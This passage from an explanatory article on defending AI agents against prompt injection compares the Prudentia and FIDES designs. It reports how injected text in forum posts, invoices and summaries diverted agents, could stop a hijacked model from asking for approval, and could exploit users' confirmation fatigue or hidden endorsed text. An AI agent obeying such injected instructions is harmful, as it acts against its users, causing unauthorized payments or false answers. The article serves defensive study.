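| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With the newer model o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals (19 compared with 37). Both language models are old by late 2026, so the differences between designs are more informative than the percentages.

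The researchers also tested Prudentia on simulated websites with injections in forum posts and software discussions. With o4-mini, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 25% of cases on one site and 53% on the other. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed more tasks because the injected text didn't distract it. But conditions were ideal for Prudentia because the tasks, posting a comment or voting for a post, didn't require the planner to read what strangers had written.

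### Asking the user

When the rules can't clear an action, the last protection is a person who approves or refuses it. The finding that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo depends on this person reviewing each request and refusing the harmful ones. But people who receive frequent requests begin to approve them without looking, which is called *confirmation fatigue*.

OpenAI has measured whether asking the user for approval prevents mistakes in workplace tasks with unclear instructions and complicated permissions. It gave its models a policy that says when to ask. Unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% with GPT-6 Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with. For Astra, unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while data leaks stayed at about 4%. These were not injection tests. The policy also relies on the model to ask, and an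 injection that takes over the model might stop it from asking. In Prudentia, the software rather than the model decides when approval is necessary.

The details shown in the approval request are just as important. If the request is to email a stranger, the customer can see the address and notice the problem. But if the invoice's extracted text contains a false account number, a request to pay the carpenter $540 will show the right name and amount, and few people check every digit of the account number.

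Hidden text is a particular concern with Prudentia because of how it reduces interruptions. If an email lists ten things to do, the agent can ask the user to *endorse* the email once instead of approving ten actions. The software then treats the whole text as trusted. A customer who opens the invoice, sees two ordinary prices and endorses it would unknowingly endorse the hidden instruction too.

Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work but suggest showing where the data came from and whether it is trusted. For converted files, the request should also show the extracted text, just as a preview shows the user a shrunken image. For a payment, the request could show the account number next to the part of the page it came from.

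### A wrong total without an action

If the customer had asked only for the total, there would be no email to block or action to confirm. The isolated model would read the false deposit and answer $740, much as models repeated the false totals in Office files. The agent would then give the customer that answer without breaking any rule.

Labels wouldn't identify the error either. The false deposit and the correct price of $480 both came from the attachment, so both would be labeled untrusted. An omission is even harder to identify because there is no text to label. If an extractor drops the pump manual's pressure limit, a well-protected agent will write the same incomplete summary as an unprotected one.

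The mistake can also spread after the conversation ends. Schneier and Raghavan point out that a summary of an earlier conversation carries the injected material. Prudentia would keep the untrusted label on the summary while it stayed in the system. But once the customer copies $740 into a message to their partner, the label is lost, and the partner has only the customer's word for the amount.
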